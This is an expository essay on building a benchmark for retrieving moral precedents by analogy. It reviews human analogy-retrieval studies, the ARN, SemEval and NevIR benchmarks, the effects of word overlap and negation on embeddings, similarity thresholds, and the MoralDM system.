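People value shared relations when they compare two stories, but seem to rely more on surface similarity when they search their memories. In the first experiment by Gentner and colleagues, 30 students read 32 stories. About a week later they read 18 new ones, each written to resemble one of the originals, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Surface matches reminded them of the original 78% of the time and analogies only 44%. Yet the same students rated the analogies a much better basis for drawing conclusions from one story to the other.

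A second experiment used all four kinds of pair and had separate groups rate them from 1 to 5:

| Kind of pair | Original recalled | Soundness of inferences | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface match | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| First-order match | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

People rated the analogies as more similar to the originals than the surface matches were, so overall similarity doesn't explain what they recalled. In a third experiment, stories that shared only objects with the original, not events or plot, still brought it to mind more often than analogies did (17% against 7%). Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the results either, because a fourth group could use the relations to tell possible matches apart when they had to choose between them.

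Gentner and colleagues explain this with a computer model called MAC/FAC ("Many are called but few are chosen"), which searches in two stages. The first is quick and crude, and the second compares the structure of the few candidates that remain. Retrieval systems that rerank a bi-encoder's results with a cross-encoder have much the same design.

Psychologists still disagree about how general the finding is. *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020) reports three story-recall experiments in which structural similarity mattered more than surface similarity. The title of a reply by Minervino and Trench (2024), *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, states the opposite conclusion. In experiments Minervino reported in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, people recalled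 distant analogies less often than stories with similar objects and events but no shared structure, though this difference disappeared with another type of surface match.

A review of about a hundred studies, described in AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?*, offers a possible reconciliation. People tend to recall cases by structure when they already have a familiar category for the situation, and by surface features when they don't. Someone who has often thought about breaking a confidence to save a life might recall S4 directly from Q1.

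On either view, asking people to think of precedents for Q1 is a risky way for a test designer to find far analogies, because many will come up with other stories about flatmates and phones. Showing them candidate precedents side by side is safer.

### How ARN was built

The most direct test of far analogies in language models is the benchmark that Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023), in *ARN*, built from short stories and proverbs. They constructed it in six steps:

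1. They took 2,500 stories from ePiC, a dataset with ten stories for each of 250 proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain".
2. GPT-3.5 listed each story's characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations. A graduate student checked 100 stories and found that over 94% of the extracted elements were really there.
3. An embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, compared stories one element at a time. Two stories matched on an element if their cosine similarity reached a threshold that the team set by hand.
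4. For each query story, the team chose a distractor with a different proverb. A distractor that matched the query on at least three of the five elements was "near", and one that matched on fewer was "far". This produced 254 near and 294 far distractors.
5. As the far analogy, they took the story with the query's proverb whose embedding was least similar to the query's.
6. For the near analogy, GPT-3.5 drafted a new story with the same proverb and some of the query's elements, and the researchers edited it.

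Each of the 548 queries appears with its distractor in two triples, one with the near analogy and one with the far analogy, for a total of 1,096. Two of the researchers checked them all and revised or removed fewer than 30.

The task is to pick the analogy over the distractor, so guessing scores 50%. The embedding model in the table is again all-mpnet-base-v2, but here it compares whole stories. The human scores come from two research assistants who each answered 120 triples.

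| Analogy | Distractor | Embedding model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | far | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| near | near | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| far | far | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| far | near | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

The last row corresponds to choosing between S4 and S3 for Q1. GPT-4 scored well below chance there, so it must often have chosen the look-alike. Worked examples in which the model first named each story's proverb raised the GPT models' scores on far analogies by up to 30 points.

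### Why the embedding model scored 1%

The way the team chose the stories made a very low score almost certain, so the score of 1.0% is weak evidence that embeddings are bad at far analogies. The team used the tested model to pick the far analogies, choosing the stories it scored as least similar to the query. They also used it to help pick the near distractors, which were stories with several similar elements.

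We can estimate the size of this effect by supposing that the model's scores had nothing to do with proverbs. With ten stories per proverb, the far analogy is the least similar to the query of the other nine. It would then beat an ordinary distractor only if the distractor scored lower than all nine, which has a probability of 10%. The model's actual score against far distractors was 12.6%. Near distractors are more similar to the query by design, so a score close to zero against them is unsurprising.

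A much better model would also have failed. Suppose a model ranks an ordinary story with the right proverb above an ordinary distractor 75% of the time. If its scores for both kinds of story follow bell curves of the same width, it will rank the least similar of nine stories with the right proverb above the distractor only about 33% of the time.

GPT-4's 29.1% is more informative, because GPT-4 was not used to choose the stories and people could solve most of the same items. The result is now dated, however.

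Using a different embedding model removes only part of the problem. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each ARN story into events, then matched the events of two stories using a smaller embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This got 20% to 24% of the far analogies right, depending on the language model, compared with an average of about 7% for all-mpnet-base-v2. Matching event by event may explain some of the difference. Scores were still far below 50%, perhaps because stories that are far apart in one embedding model are usually far apart in another.

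Embeddings did much better on the stories from the 1993 experiments. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems in which both candidates have the same characters and mostly the same events, but only one has the same causal structure as the source. In one problem's source story, a principal raises his own salary but not the teachers', and a teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. In both candidates, a sailor called McGhee attacks the captain's cabin with dynamite. In the true analogy, he attacks because the captain has taken a holiday but refused to give the crew one. In the false one, he attacks first, out of impatience.

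Embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model, were closer to the true analogy in 78% of the problems, while people chose it 84.7% of the time. There were only 18 problems, so the 95% Wilson interval for BERT's result runs from 55% to 91%. The difficulty of a problem for BERT was almost uncorrelated with its difficulty for people (−0.03), and many of BERT's similarity scores for the two candidates were close.

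The wording may also have helped BERT. In the McGhee problem, the word "revenge" appears in the source and the true analogy but not in the false one, and the true analogy follows the source almost sentence by sentence. Inani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell, who reworded the correct stories to make them look less like the source. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%.

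So the ARN figure underestimates how well embeddings recognise an analogy, and the 78% may overestimate it. The two tests also differ in how they treat surface similarity. The 18 problems hold it roughly level, whereas the hardest part of ARN sets it against the right answer, just as S3 sets it against S4.

### Newer tests and newer models

A larger test of story similarity comes from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) collected plot summaries from Wikipedia and asked which of two stories was more similar to a third in course of action, outcome and abstract theme. In an example from the instructions, Anna loses her purse and a stranger returns it. The right match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns an engagement ring, not one in which a man finds his own lost backpack.

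The best system that compared the stories directly was right 78% of the time. The best one that used embeddings was right 72% of the time, and it embedded only a description of each story's course of action. For comparison, counting shared words was right 56% of the time.

These scores come from unusually hard items. Hatzel and colleagues kept only triples on which two commercial language models disagreed, because such models had solved unfiltered triples very well in a pilot. They estimate that a single annotator was right about 78% of the time, and that at most 89% of the final labels are correct. The best system was therefore about as accurate as a single annotator.

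This test also has a milder version of ARN's selection problem. Hatzel and colleagues used story-emb, an embedding model trained for stories, to find candidates, and corrected its scores for ordinary sentence similarity. On the finished test, story-emb got 63.25%, below the 66.75% of e5, the general model it was built from. They attribute this to having selected candidates that story-emb scored as very similar to the query. With 400 triples, the 3.5-point gap could also be chance, but they rightly warn that comparing story-emb with other models on this dataset may be unfair.

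The systems may have partly learned to match stories by genre. Those that did better at the task also tended to group stories of the same genre together (a correlation of 0.67). Similarly, a retriever could match Q1 with S4 because both are about people in danger. This is a reason to include distractors in which someone is also in danger but the verdict depends on something else.

More recent models do well on the ARN stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found the original triples "trivially solvable" in preliminary tests, so they made the task harder. A model had to score 20 candidate stories for each query, including several right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored a right answer above a wrong one about 89% of the time, and their mean average precision was about 0.82. Both models date from late 2025, so the strongest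 current ones would probably do better. However, the right answers included both near and far analogies, and there is no separate score for the far ones to compare with GPT-4's 29.1%.

Two small open Llama models ordered right and wrong answers correctly 45% to 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and their mean average precision was about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues also looked for the analogies inside a small Llama model by comparing its internal representations of the stories. Cosine similarity reached 0.32 and a small trained classifier reached 0.35. If the candidate sets were comparable, these scores are also roughly at chance.

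This means that a strong language model could probably recognise S4 as a match for Q1 if it saw both. It is much less clear that an embedding model would find S4 in a store of a hundred thousand cases.

### From proverbs to moral reasons

ARN can't simply be relabelled as a moral test, because cases that share a proverb don't always share a moral reason. "Better safe than sorry" fits both a nurse who reads a diary to prevent a suicide and an employer who reads everyone's private messages in case somebody is planning to resign. Most people would approve of the nurse and condemn the employer.

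Khojasteh and colleagues doubt that a shared proverb makes two stories analogous. In some ARN pairs the whole sequence of events corresponds, but in others only the ending does. Some pairs illustrate the same rule through opposite events, such as one story about faithful children and another about unfaithful ones. A moral version would pair someone who keeps a promise with someone who breaks one. Both cases are about promising, but they have opposite verdicts, and the better precedent depends on what happens in the query.

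A moral far analogy should therefore start from a written reason. For Q1, the reason might be "Someone looks at another person's private words without permission because this seems the only way to prevent that person's death." This doesn't mention a flat, phone or hospital. It shouldn't mention suicide either, or S4 wouldn't qualify. But it can't be much more general, because a reason that referred only to "preventing harm" would also cover the employer, who might say that resignations harm the company.

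The designer should then list the other facts that must hold in any case with this reason. The danger must be serious, there must be no time to ask, and the person must look at no more than necessary. In S4, a reader might wonder whether the warden could have radioed the climber. Minimal pairs rarely raise this problem because almost everything stays the same, but a new setting adds dozens of facts, any of which could matter.

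Ideally, the writer of the new case hasn't seen the old one. A writer who knows Q1 will tend to copy its sentence structure even while changing the nouns, and a retriever can then match the cases by that structure. Khojasteh and colleagues found this in another set of story analogies, where a judge "made a sentence for the crime" in one story and a doctor "made a diagnosis of the disease" in the matching one. The writer should receive only the reason, the list of facts, and a randomly chosen setting. Choosing the setting at random also avoids the mistake made in ARN, where an embedding model decided which cases were far apart. The designer can still measure the distance afterwards with a model that isn't in the test.

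Each far analogy also needs a partner with the opposite verdict, such as S5 for S4, so that the tester can calculate paired accuracy with Q1 and Q2. The partner also helps the tester check whether Q1 and S4 are permissible for the same reason. Removing the danger and the wish to help turns Q1 into Q2 and S4 into S5, and should change both verdicts from permissible to wrong. If only one verdict changes, the two cases probably don't depend on the same reason.

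### Checking the match with raters

S4 has a weakness that this check wouldn't reveal. The climber presumably wants to be rescued, but the friend in Q1 may not want anyone to intervene. A rater who thinks adults have a right to refuse help could approve of the warden and still condemn the flatmate. A rater who gave the same verdict on both might have different reasons for each. So raters have to confirm the match as well as the verdicts.

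One group of raters should judge the cases one at a time, without knowing that they belong together. A second group should see Q1 with S3, S4, S5 and an unrelated case, choose the one that would help most in deciding Q1, and explain why in a sentence. They shouldn't see the recorded judgments or the designer's reason, and they should be able to answer "none of these". Other raters should do the same for Q2. The order of the candidates should vary between raters, because Hatzel and colleagues' annotators chose whichever story came first about 58% of the time.

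The written explanations matter because people can agree on a match without agreeing on why. Hatzel and colleagues asked annotators to tick the aspects that contributed significantly to their choice. Annotators ticked the abstract theme 98.6% of the time, which makes that answer almost useless. Their agreement on each of the three aspects was close to chance. For a moral test, a third group could read only the explanations and match each to the designer's reason or to one of several plausible alternatives. If most explanations for choosing S4 are about mountains or women in danger, the pair needs rewriting.

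Two or three raters per item would be too few. If each rater is right 78% of the time, as in the SemEval task, and their errors are independent, the majority of five will be right about 93% of the time and the majority of nine about 97%. The true figures are probably lower, because people with similar values will make the same errors about moral cases. The 75% agreement threshold suggested for verdicts would be a sensible minimum here too, but showing that a match meets it could again take around a hundred raters.

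S1 and S4 are both good precedents for Q1, so returning S1 first is not an error. To test whether the retriever can find S4, which is less similar to Q1, the tester has to remove S1 and every other close match from the store before running the query, but leave S3 in.

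## Separating moral content from shared wording

If a test contains only minimal pairs and far analogies, word overlap can spoil its results. The cases that should rank low are light edits of the query and share most of its words, while the cases that should rank high come from another setting and share almost none, so lower overlap predicts a higher correct rank.

In Q1, "A flatmate reads a friend's messages because she fears that the friend will attempt suicide that night," changing "attempt suicide" to "cancel dinner" makes the intrusion wrong. The Jaccard index is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number they use between them. For Q1 and the dinner case it is 12/16, or 0.75. For Q1 and S4, the hut warden who opens a lost climber's letter, it is 2/32, or 0.06. A program that preferred cases with few words in common would correctly rank S4 closer to Q1 than the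 dinner case, even if it represented nothing about privacy or danger. A retriever that represents the moral difference well, but gives more weight to wording, would rank the dinner case closer.

Word overlap can also give the right answer away, and it does so in the original diary cases. Written out in full, S2 is "A nurse reads a patient's diary out of curiosity", and Q2 is the same sentence about a flatmate and a friend's messages. The Jaccard indices are:

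| Query | S1 (nurse, fears suicide) | S2 (nurse, curious) | S4 (warden, storm) | S5 (warden, idle hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (flatmate, fears suicide) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| Q2 (flatmate, curious) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

A program that only counts shared words passes the pair S1 and S2 but fails on S4 and S5, because it scores S4 slightly higher than S5 for both queries. Passing S4 and S5 is therefore much better evidence that a retriever represents motives.

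The influence of wording is hard to measure once the cases have been written. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 148 short cases about breaking a rule, such as jumping a queue. They checked whether its verdicts were more alike for cases with more similar texts. The correlation was 0.19 overall but 0.90 for cases about a bathroom queue, which they took as a sign that the model depended on the literal text. But similarly worded cases often deserve similar verdicts, and a model with perfect judgment would then show a high correlation too. It is safer to write the cases so that the wording and the correct verdict vary independently.

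### Crossing the decision with the wording

Frias did this for instructions, in an audit of software that treats two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above a fixed cutoff. One program was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that changed the meaning. In one of those 56, "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug", but the similarity was still 0.96, above the cutoff of 0.60.

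This happens because people can usually reverse an instruction with a word or two, while restating it faithfully in fresh words replaces nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. The dinner case and S4 have almost the same figures with Q1.

To separate the two factors, Frias built a set in which each original text, the anchor, has four variants:

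| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | a light edit that keeps the meaning | a full restatement |
| Opposite decision | a light edit that reverses the meaning | a reversal in new words |

One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to judge whether a rewritten instruction still respected a constraint. Each task had 10 anchors with four pairs each, for a total of 80 pairs. Frias matched the overlap for each anchor without running any embedding model. Nine configurations of seven embedding models then scored all the pairs, giving 18 combinations of configuration and task.

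Frias first imitated a naive test by using only two of the four cells, the close reversals and the distant restatements. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement, so AUROC, the probability that a right case scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.000. In the other five, it was at most 0.040.

When the test used all four cells and compared only pairs with the same level of overlap, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of 0.74 on one task and 0.73 on the other. The naive test used the same embedding models and a subset of the same texts. Its score of 0.000 came from the choice of pairs together with the models' strong response to wording, so it does not show that embeddings get meaning backwards.

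Cosine similarity was highly sensitive to wording in all nine configurations. When the decision was the same and only the wording differed, it separated close from distant variants with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000, partly because the two levels of overlap were far apart. For smaller differences within a level, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.93.

The configurations differed much more in how well they detected the decision. The configuration used in the audited software scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks, about chance. The two best models, bge and mxbai, distinguished close reversals from equally close paraphrases with an AUROC of about 0.90 on the first task, and 0.79 and 0.82 respectively on the second.

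A sentence and its negation can have very similar embeddings, but this shows little until one knows how similar the embeddings would be after a harmless edit of the same size. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the usual explanation for the similarity, which is that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, so "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get very similar embeddings. In an early comparison by Frias, reversals changed the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and this was briefly a headline result. Once overlap was held constant, reversals changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

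The naive comparison is still useful for testing whether a right precedent in unfamiliar words can outrank a wrong one in familiar words. In a store full of near-copies, S4 will often be ranked against something like the dinner case. If moral cases behave like these instructions, S4 will nearly always rank lower, but the result can't show why. The embedding model may not represent the reason at all, or it may represent the reason but give more weight to wording. A better reranking stage is more likely to help in the second case. Results on ARN's hardest items are ambiguous in the same way, because an embedding model helped to choose them.

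The study is small, and most of the confidence intervals for a single level of overlap include chance. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons between close reversals and close paraphrases were clearly better than chance. Frias worked alone, one annotator supplied the labels, and one language model generated the texts, all short instructions about software or clinical work. The gap between 0.000 and 0.440–0.815 is too large to be sampling error, but the ranking of the embedding models could easily change with other texts.

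None of the texts was a moral case. Moral cases may be easier because "cancel dinner" differs from "attempt suicide" in subject as well as in moral weight, but they may also be harder because the verdict can depend on an inference left to the reader.

### Why no single threshold worked

A retriever that always returns the top three cases needs no similarity threshold. But Feng and colleagues propose adding queries without a good precedent to the repository as new cases, so the system also has to detect those queries. The obvious way is to set a minimum similarity.

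Suppose an embedding model gives these invented similarities to a query:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right precedent | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Wrong precedent | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The model ranks the right precedent above the wrong one at both levels of word overlap. But a threshold of 0.90 rejects the right precedent with low overlap, and lowering it to 0.55 admits the wrong precedent with high overlap. Every threshold produces at least one error, because the wrong precedent with high overlap scores higher than the right one with low overlap. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), on software that reuses stored answers, makes the general point that if an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid match also admits the invalid one.

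In Frias's data, the best thresholds for close and distant pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Five thresholds taken from existing software and published advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, did badly with every embedding model. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right pairs accepted and the share of wrong pairs rejected, ranged from 45% to 70%, with a median of 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

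Correcting the threshold for word overlap did not work reliably, though Frias had predicted that it would. A formula that combined cosine similarity with the Jaccard index had a balanced accuracy of 75% on one set of rewritten instructions but only 53% on a set from a separate writing session. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index with their originals of between 0.11 and 0.50 in the first set and between 0.06 and 0.79 in the second. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the writing session, so the correction no longer fitted. Moral pairs should therefore come from several writers, and any correction should be tested on cases by writers whose work was not used to develop it.

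Studies of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, found the same problem on far more data. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) examined 45,000 classification prompts. Correct and incorrect matches had almost the same average similarity (0.84 and 0.85), and the best similarity threshold varied from 0.71 to 1.0 across stored prompts. Their system sometimes runs the language model to check whether the stored answer would have been right, and uses these checks to learn a separate threshold for each stored prompt. A case store could use the same method, but each check would need a group of raters.

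A very high threshold produces fewer errors but also fewer matches. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 on a set of search queries cut the error rate from 34.3% to 1.4%, but the share of queries that received a stored answer fell from 85.6% to 10.9%. The loss would probably be worse for moral precedents, because it would include most far analogies.

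Thresholds don't carry over from one embedding model to another either. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that randomly paired queries have an average cosine similarity of about 0 with MiniLM, but 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. A threshold of 0.6 would be fairly strict for MiniLM, but with gte-base it would accept many unrelated cases.

### Four moral cases around one query

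The moral version needs one stored case for each cell. These are four cases for Q1, with their Jaccard indices:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right precedent | A flatmate opens a friend's emails because she fears that the friend will attempt suicide that night. (0.75) | S4: While a climber was lost in a storm, the warden of a mountain hut opened her sealed letter to work out her route. (0.06) |
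| Wrong precedent | A flatmate reads a friend's messages because she fears that the friend will cancel dinner that night. (0.75) | S5: While a climber was out in fine weather, the warden of a mountain hut opened her sealed letter to pass an idle hour. (0.06) |

A fair comparison needs both the email case and S5, though test designers usually leave them out because the email case looks too easy and S5 looks irrelevant. The email case shows how much a two-word edit changes similarity when the verdict stays the same. S5 shows how similar a case about wardens and letters is to Q1 when it lacks the right reason. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) presents a test that covers only the left column. It has six sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ by at most one content word, and some pairs use a synonym while others use an antonym or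 a negation.

S5 works only because it also concerns private words. If it were about a stolen bicycle, a retriever could rank S4 first by matching the subject of privacy, without using the reason for opening the letter.

The rows are "right precedent" and "wrong precedent", whereas Frias used the same decision and the opposite decision. Matching the verdict isn't enough for moral cases, because S3, the flatmate with permission, has the same verdict as Q1 but for a different reason. A fuller design would add a third row for cases like S3.

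In the two main scoring comparisons, the email case should rank above the dinner case, and S4 should rank above S5. The results belong in separate columns because a retriever may do well on close wording and fail on distant wording. A third comparison, S4 against the dinner case, repeats the naive test and shows how the retriever would perform on a store full of near-copies.

The dinner case should also serve as a query, so that a retriever can't succeed just by favoring emergencies. S5 should then rank above S4. Among the close cases, someone who opens a friend's emails for fear of a cancelled dinner should rank above Q1, which is now the wrong precedent. The email case and Q1 both have a Jaccard index of 0.75 with the new query.

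Two edits with the same Jaccard index can change the meaning by different amounts. "Emails" means nearly the same as "messages", but "cancel dinner" means something very different from "attempt suicide". A retriever could therefore rank the email case higher because its subject has changed less. To control for this, some of the right precedents should contain a large change of subject that doesn't matter morally, such as "A goalkeeper reads a teammate's messages because she fears that the teammate will attempt suicide that night." This also has a Jaccard index of 0.75 with Q1. If a retriever ranks the goalkeeper case above the dinner case, it is more likely to be responding to the danger.

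### Other cues to balance

Length is the easiest cue to measure. Q1 and its two close cases have 17 words each, and S4 and S5 have 23 each.

Retrievers respond to length and to several other features unrelated to an answer's content. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested embedding-based retrievers on 250 factual questions for each feature, changing one feature at a time. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that were shorter, had the answer near the beginning, spelled a name exactly as the question did, or repeated the name.

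The effects were much worse in combination. In each pair, one passage named the subject of the question three times but didn't contain the answer, while the other contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. The test is extreme, and most of the models are now old, but a moral case could have the same features. A short story that keeps mentioning a flatmate and her friend's messages might outrank a long one in which the right reason comes up once, near the end.

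Even the four cases above don't balance the order of facts. The email edit changes the third and sixth words of Q1, while the dinner edit changes the fourteenth and fifteenth. If the start of a text counts for more in the similarity score, the email edit will lower the score more than it should and put the right precedent at a disadvantage. To balance the order, half of the anchors could put the reason first: "Because she fears that a friend will attempt suicide that night, a flatmate reads the friend's messages."

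The size of the edit matters too. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either "not" or a harmless article such as "the" at random places in English and Dutch sentences, so that both edits added one word. They measured the overlap between the two distributions of similarity, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). For a Dutch model, the overlap was 0.02 on short descriptions of job skills. On Dutch web text, it was 0.09 for short sentences and 0.29 for sentences of all lengths, probably because one word matters less in a longer sentence. Long and short moral cases should therefore appear equally often in every cell.

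Two other models had overlaps above 0.94 on every dataset, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to strong sensitivity to word position. That conclusion needs checking because, for one of these models, MPNET, some sentences with an added article had a similarity close to −1 with the original, which is very odd for nearly identical texts. Sauter and Schirmer found an average similarity of 0.90 when they used an MPNET model to compare lightly edited moral dilemmas with their originals.

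Emotional vocabulary is harder to balance because it can change the verdict as well as the embedding. Sauter and Schirmer added vivid descriptions of suffering to some of their dilemmas, such as the "terrified screams" of hostages, while keeping the outcomes the same. People became about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act. The emotional versions were also longer, averaging 49 words compared with 36 for the originals, so even a careful edit can change both emotional wording and length.

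In the diary cases, "fears" and "suicide" appear only in the permissible versions, so a retriever could match Q1 with S1 by their anxious tone. The dinner case keeps "fears" but still sounds much lighter than Q1. A case in which a flatmate reads the messages "because she fears that the friend will report abuse that night" is as grim as Q1 and has the same length and word overlap, but most readers would condemn the flatmate.

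Words that reveal the verdict, such as "snoop" and "pry", are simpler to deal with, because a word list can catch most of them.

Test texts can end up unbalanced even when the writer tries to control for shared wording. Frias first wrote the texts by hand with this confound in mind, but the average overlap was still 0.72 in one group and 0.52 in the group that was supposed to match it. The final set passed a significance test for balance, but such a test can miss a sizeable difference with ten pairs per cell.

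A more informative check treats each cue as a retriever. The designer ranks the cases by word overlap alone, then by length alone, then by the number of emotional words, and counts how often each ranking puts the right precedent first. Each should do so about half the time. In the example, overlap ties on the close cases but very slightly favours S4 over S5 (2/32 against 2/34), so other anchors should have the opposite imbalance. The check also needs enough anchors, because an even split among only 10 has a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, which is consistent with a serious imbalance.

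## How retrievers perform on comparable tests

The closest thing to a direct test of moral retrieval seems to be a small 2015 experiment with MoralDM, a program that solves moral dilemmas by comparing them with solved ones. It used only eight cases, which came in confusable pairs and were written as logical formulas, not text. The larger tests of modern text retrievers use factual paragraphs, image captions and court decisions, so applying their results to a moral case about a nurse and a diary requires some care.

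### Eight trolley problems

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that compares each new dilemma with every solved case in its memory. It also applies fixed moral rules, which prevail if the two methods disagree. Comparing every case ensures that the best precedent isn't overlooked, but it would take too long with a large store. Blass and Forbus therefore replaced the full comparison with MAC/FAC, a two-stage model of human memory, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015).

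The first stage represents each case as a list of numbers that reflects what the case contains but not how its parts fit together. It takes the dot product of the new case's list with each stored case's list and passes on the three highest-scoring cases, or fewer if the others score well below the best. The second stage compares the new case with each of these candidates using the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which applies structure mapping and scores the match. SME also carries over facts that only the stored case contains, so if the stored case includes the decision to act, the program infers the corresponding decision for the new one.

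The eight dilemmas came from a psychology study by Waldmann and Dieterich and formed four pairs. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first version, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the second, they can throw a guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted the first act and rejected the second. Blass and Forbus explain this by the principle of double effect, which permits a death as a side effect of preventing greater harm but not as the means of preventing it.

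For the patio dilemma, the right precedents are the three other dilemmas in which the death is a side effect, all with different settings. The four wrong precedents include the other bomb story, which is almost a copy of the patio dilemma. The program's task is therefore much like ranking S4, the hut warden in the storm, above the dinner case for Q1.

Blass and Forbus tested each dilemma with every possible library drawn from the other seven. They compared three ways of using MAC/FAC, with a full SME comparison as a baseline. MAC/FAC searched individual cases in the first condition, merged cases in the second, and both in the third. A program called SAGE built the merged cases by combining similar cases and giving little weight to facts that few of them shared.

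| What the program searched | Accuracy with all seven cases | Trials that needed a second search |
|---|---|---|
| Merged cases | 100% | 25% |
| Merged and individual cases | 100% | 25% |
| Individual cases | 75% | 35% |
| Every case, compared in full | 100% | none |

Accuracy at first rose with the size of the library, mainly because a larger library is more likely to contain a right precedent, and no method could answer without one. The chance that a library contains at least one of the three right precedents is 43% for one case, 71% for two, 89% for three, 97% for four and 100% for five or more.

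The search over individual cases reached nearly 100% accuracy with four cases, then fell to 75% with seven. Blass and Forbus attribute the fall to the extra wrong precedents. MAC/FAC often returned fewer than three cases, and the program repeated the search only once, so it could run out of attempts before reaching a right precedent. Blass and Forbus expect accuracy to rise steadily with much larger libraries. That seems doubtful for a library that grows by adding near-copies, since near-copies caused the fall.

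These numbers are very uncertain. With seven stored cases there were only eight trials, so 75% means six right answers. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 41% to 93%. Even eight out of eight is consistent with a true rate as low as 68%.

Fixed rules also helped the program by working out, before each search, whether the death was a means or a side effect. Each stored case came with a justification that included this fact. The program then rejected any precedent whose implications contradicted facts it already had, so it could give the right answer or no answer, but never a wrong one. A text retriever has to find the decisive detail itself, and nothing removes the wrong cases from its list. Blass and Forbus don't report how often the first case retrieved was a right one, which would be the figure to compare with paired accuracy.

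They report that the 2008 version of MoralDM was right at most 75% of the time on the same eight cases. However, the two sets of cases may differ, because Dehghani and colleagues write that people chose the option with the worse total outcome in all of their scenarios, which isn't true of the patio dilemma.

### Paragraphs that differ by a negation

NevIR, the benchmark by Weller and colleagues, has the paired structure that a moral test needs. It contains 2,556 pairs of paragraphs, 1,383 of them reserved for testing. The paragraphs average about 113 words, and most pairs differ by five to ten words. The paragraphs in one pair differ on whether steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada or everywhere, including those two countries.

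Crowd workers wrote one query for each paragraph. For the coins, they asked which countries did not replace nickel in one query and which did in the other. Each query had to include enough detail to identify the passage in a large collection and be answerable from only one of the two paragraphs. The answer had to be a phrase from the text, because a yes-or-no question can be answered from either paragraph.

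In early trials, the workers tended to copy words that appeared in only one of the paragraphs. Weller and colleagues then banned all such words from the queries, including "except" in the queries about the coins. This is why TF-IDF, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, passed only 2% of the pairs. Every word in a query now appears in both paragraphs or in neither, so the formula can separate the paragraphs only by their length and by how often they repeat a word. Those differences usually favour the same paragraph for both queries. The few passes came from partial matches that the ban didn't cover, such as "version" and "versions". The 2% therefore doesn't measure how well word matching works on ordinary queries.

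The original diary cases would break the NevIR rule, since Q1 shares the words "fears", "attempt" and "suicide" with S1 but not with S2. To follow the rule, the writer of Q1 would have to describe the danger differently, perhaps by writing that the friend "might not live until morning".

Random guessing passes 25% of the pairs. All nine bi-encoders in the 2023 study scored lower, between 6.8% and 11.1%. Two versions of ColBERT, the late-interaction model, scored 13.0% and 19.7%. The cross-encoders ranged from 22.4% to 50.6%, and the largest scored highest. Three people each got the same ten pairs right, though with only ten pairs the Wilson interval goes down to 72%.

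Most of the bi-encoders' errors came from ranking the same paragraph first for both queries. Their embeddings of the two paragraphs were nearly identical, so a slight overall bias toward one could decide both rankings. Other errors reversed both rankings. RocketQA, a bi-encoder, got both queries wrong in about 20% of pairs and both right in fewer than 10%, so its triplet accuracy was about 45%. It showed no sign of using the negation correctly.

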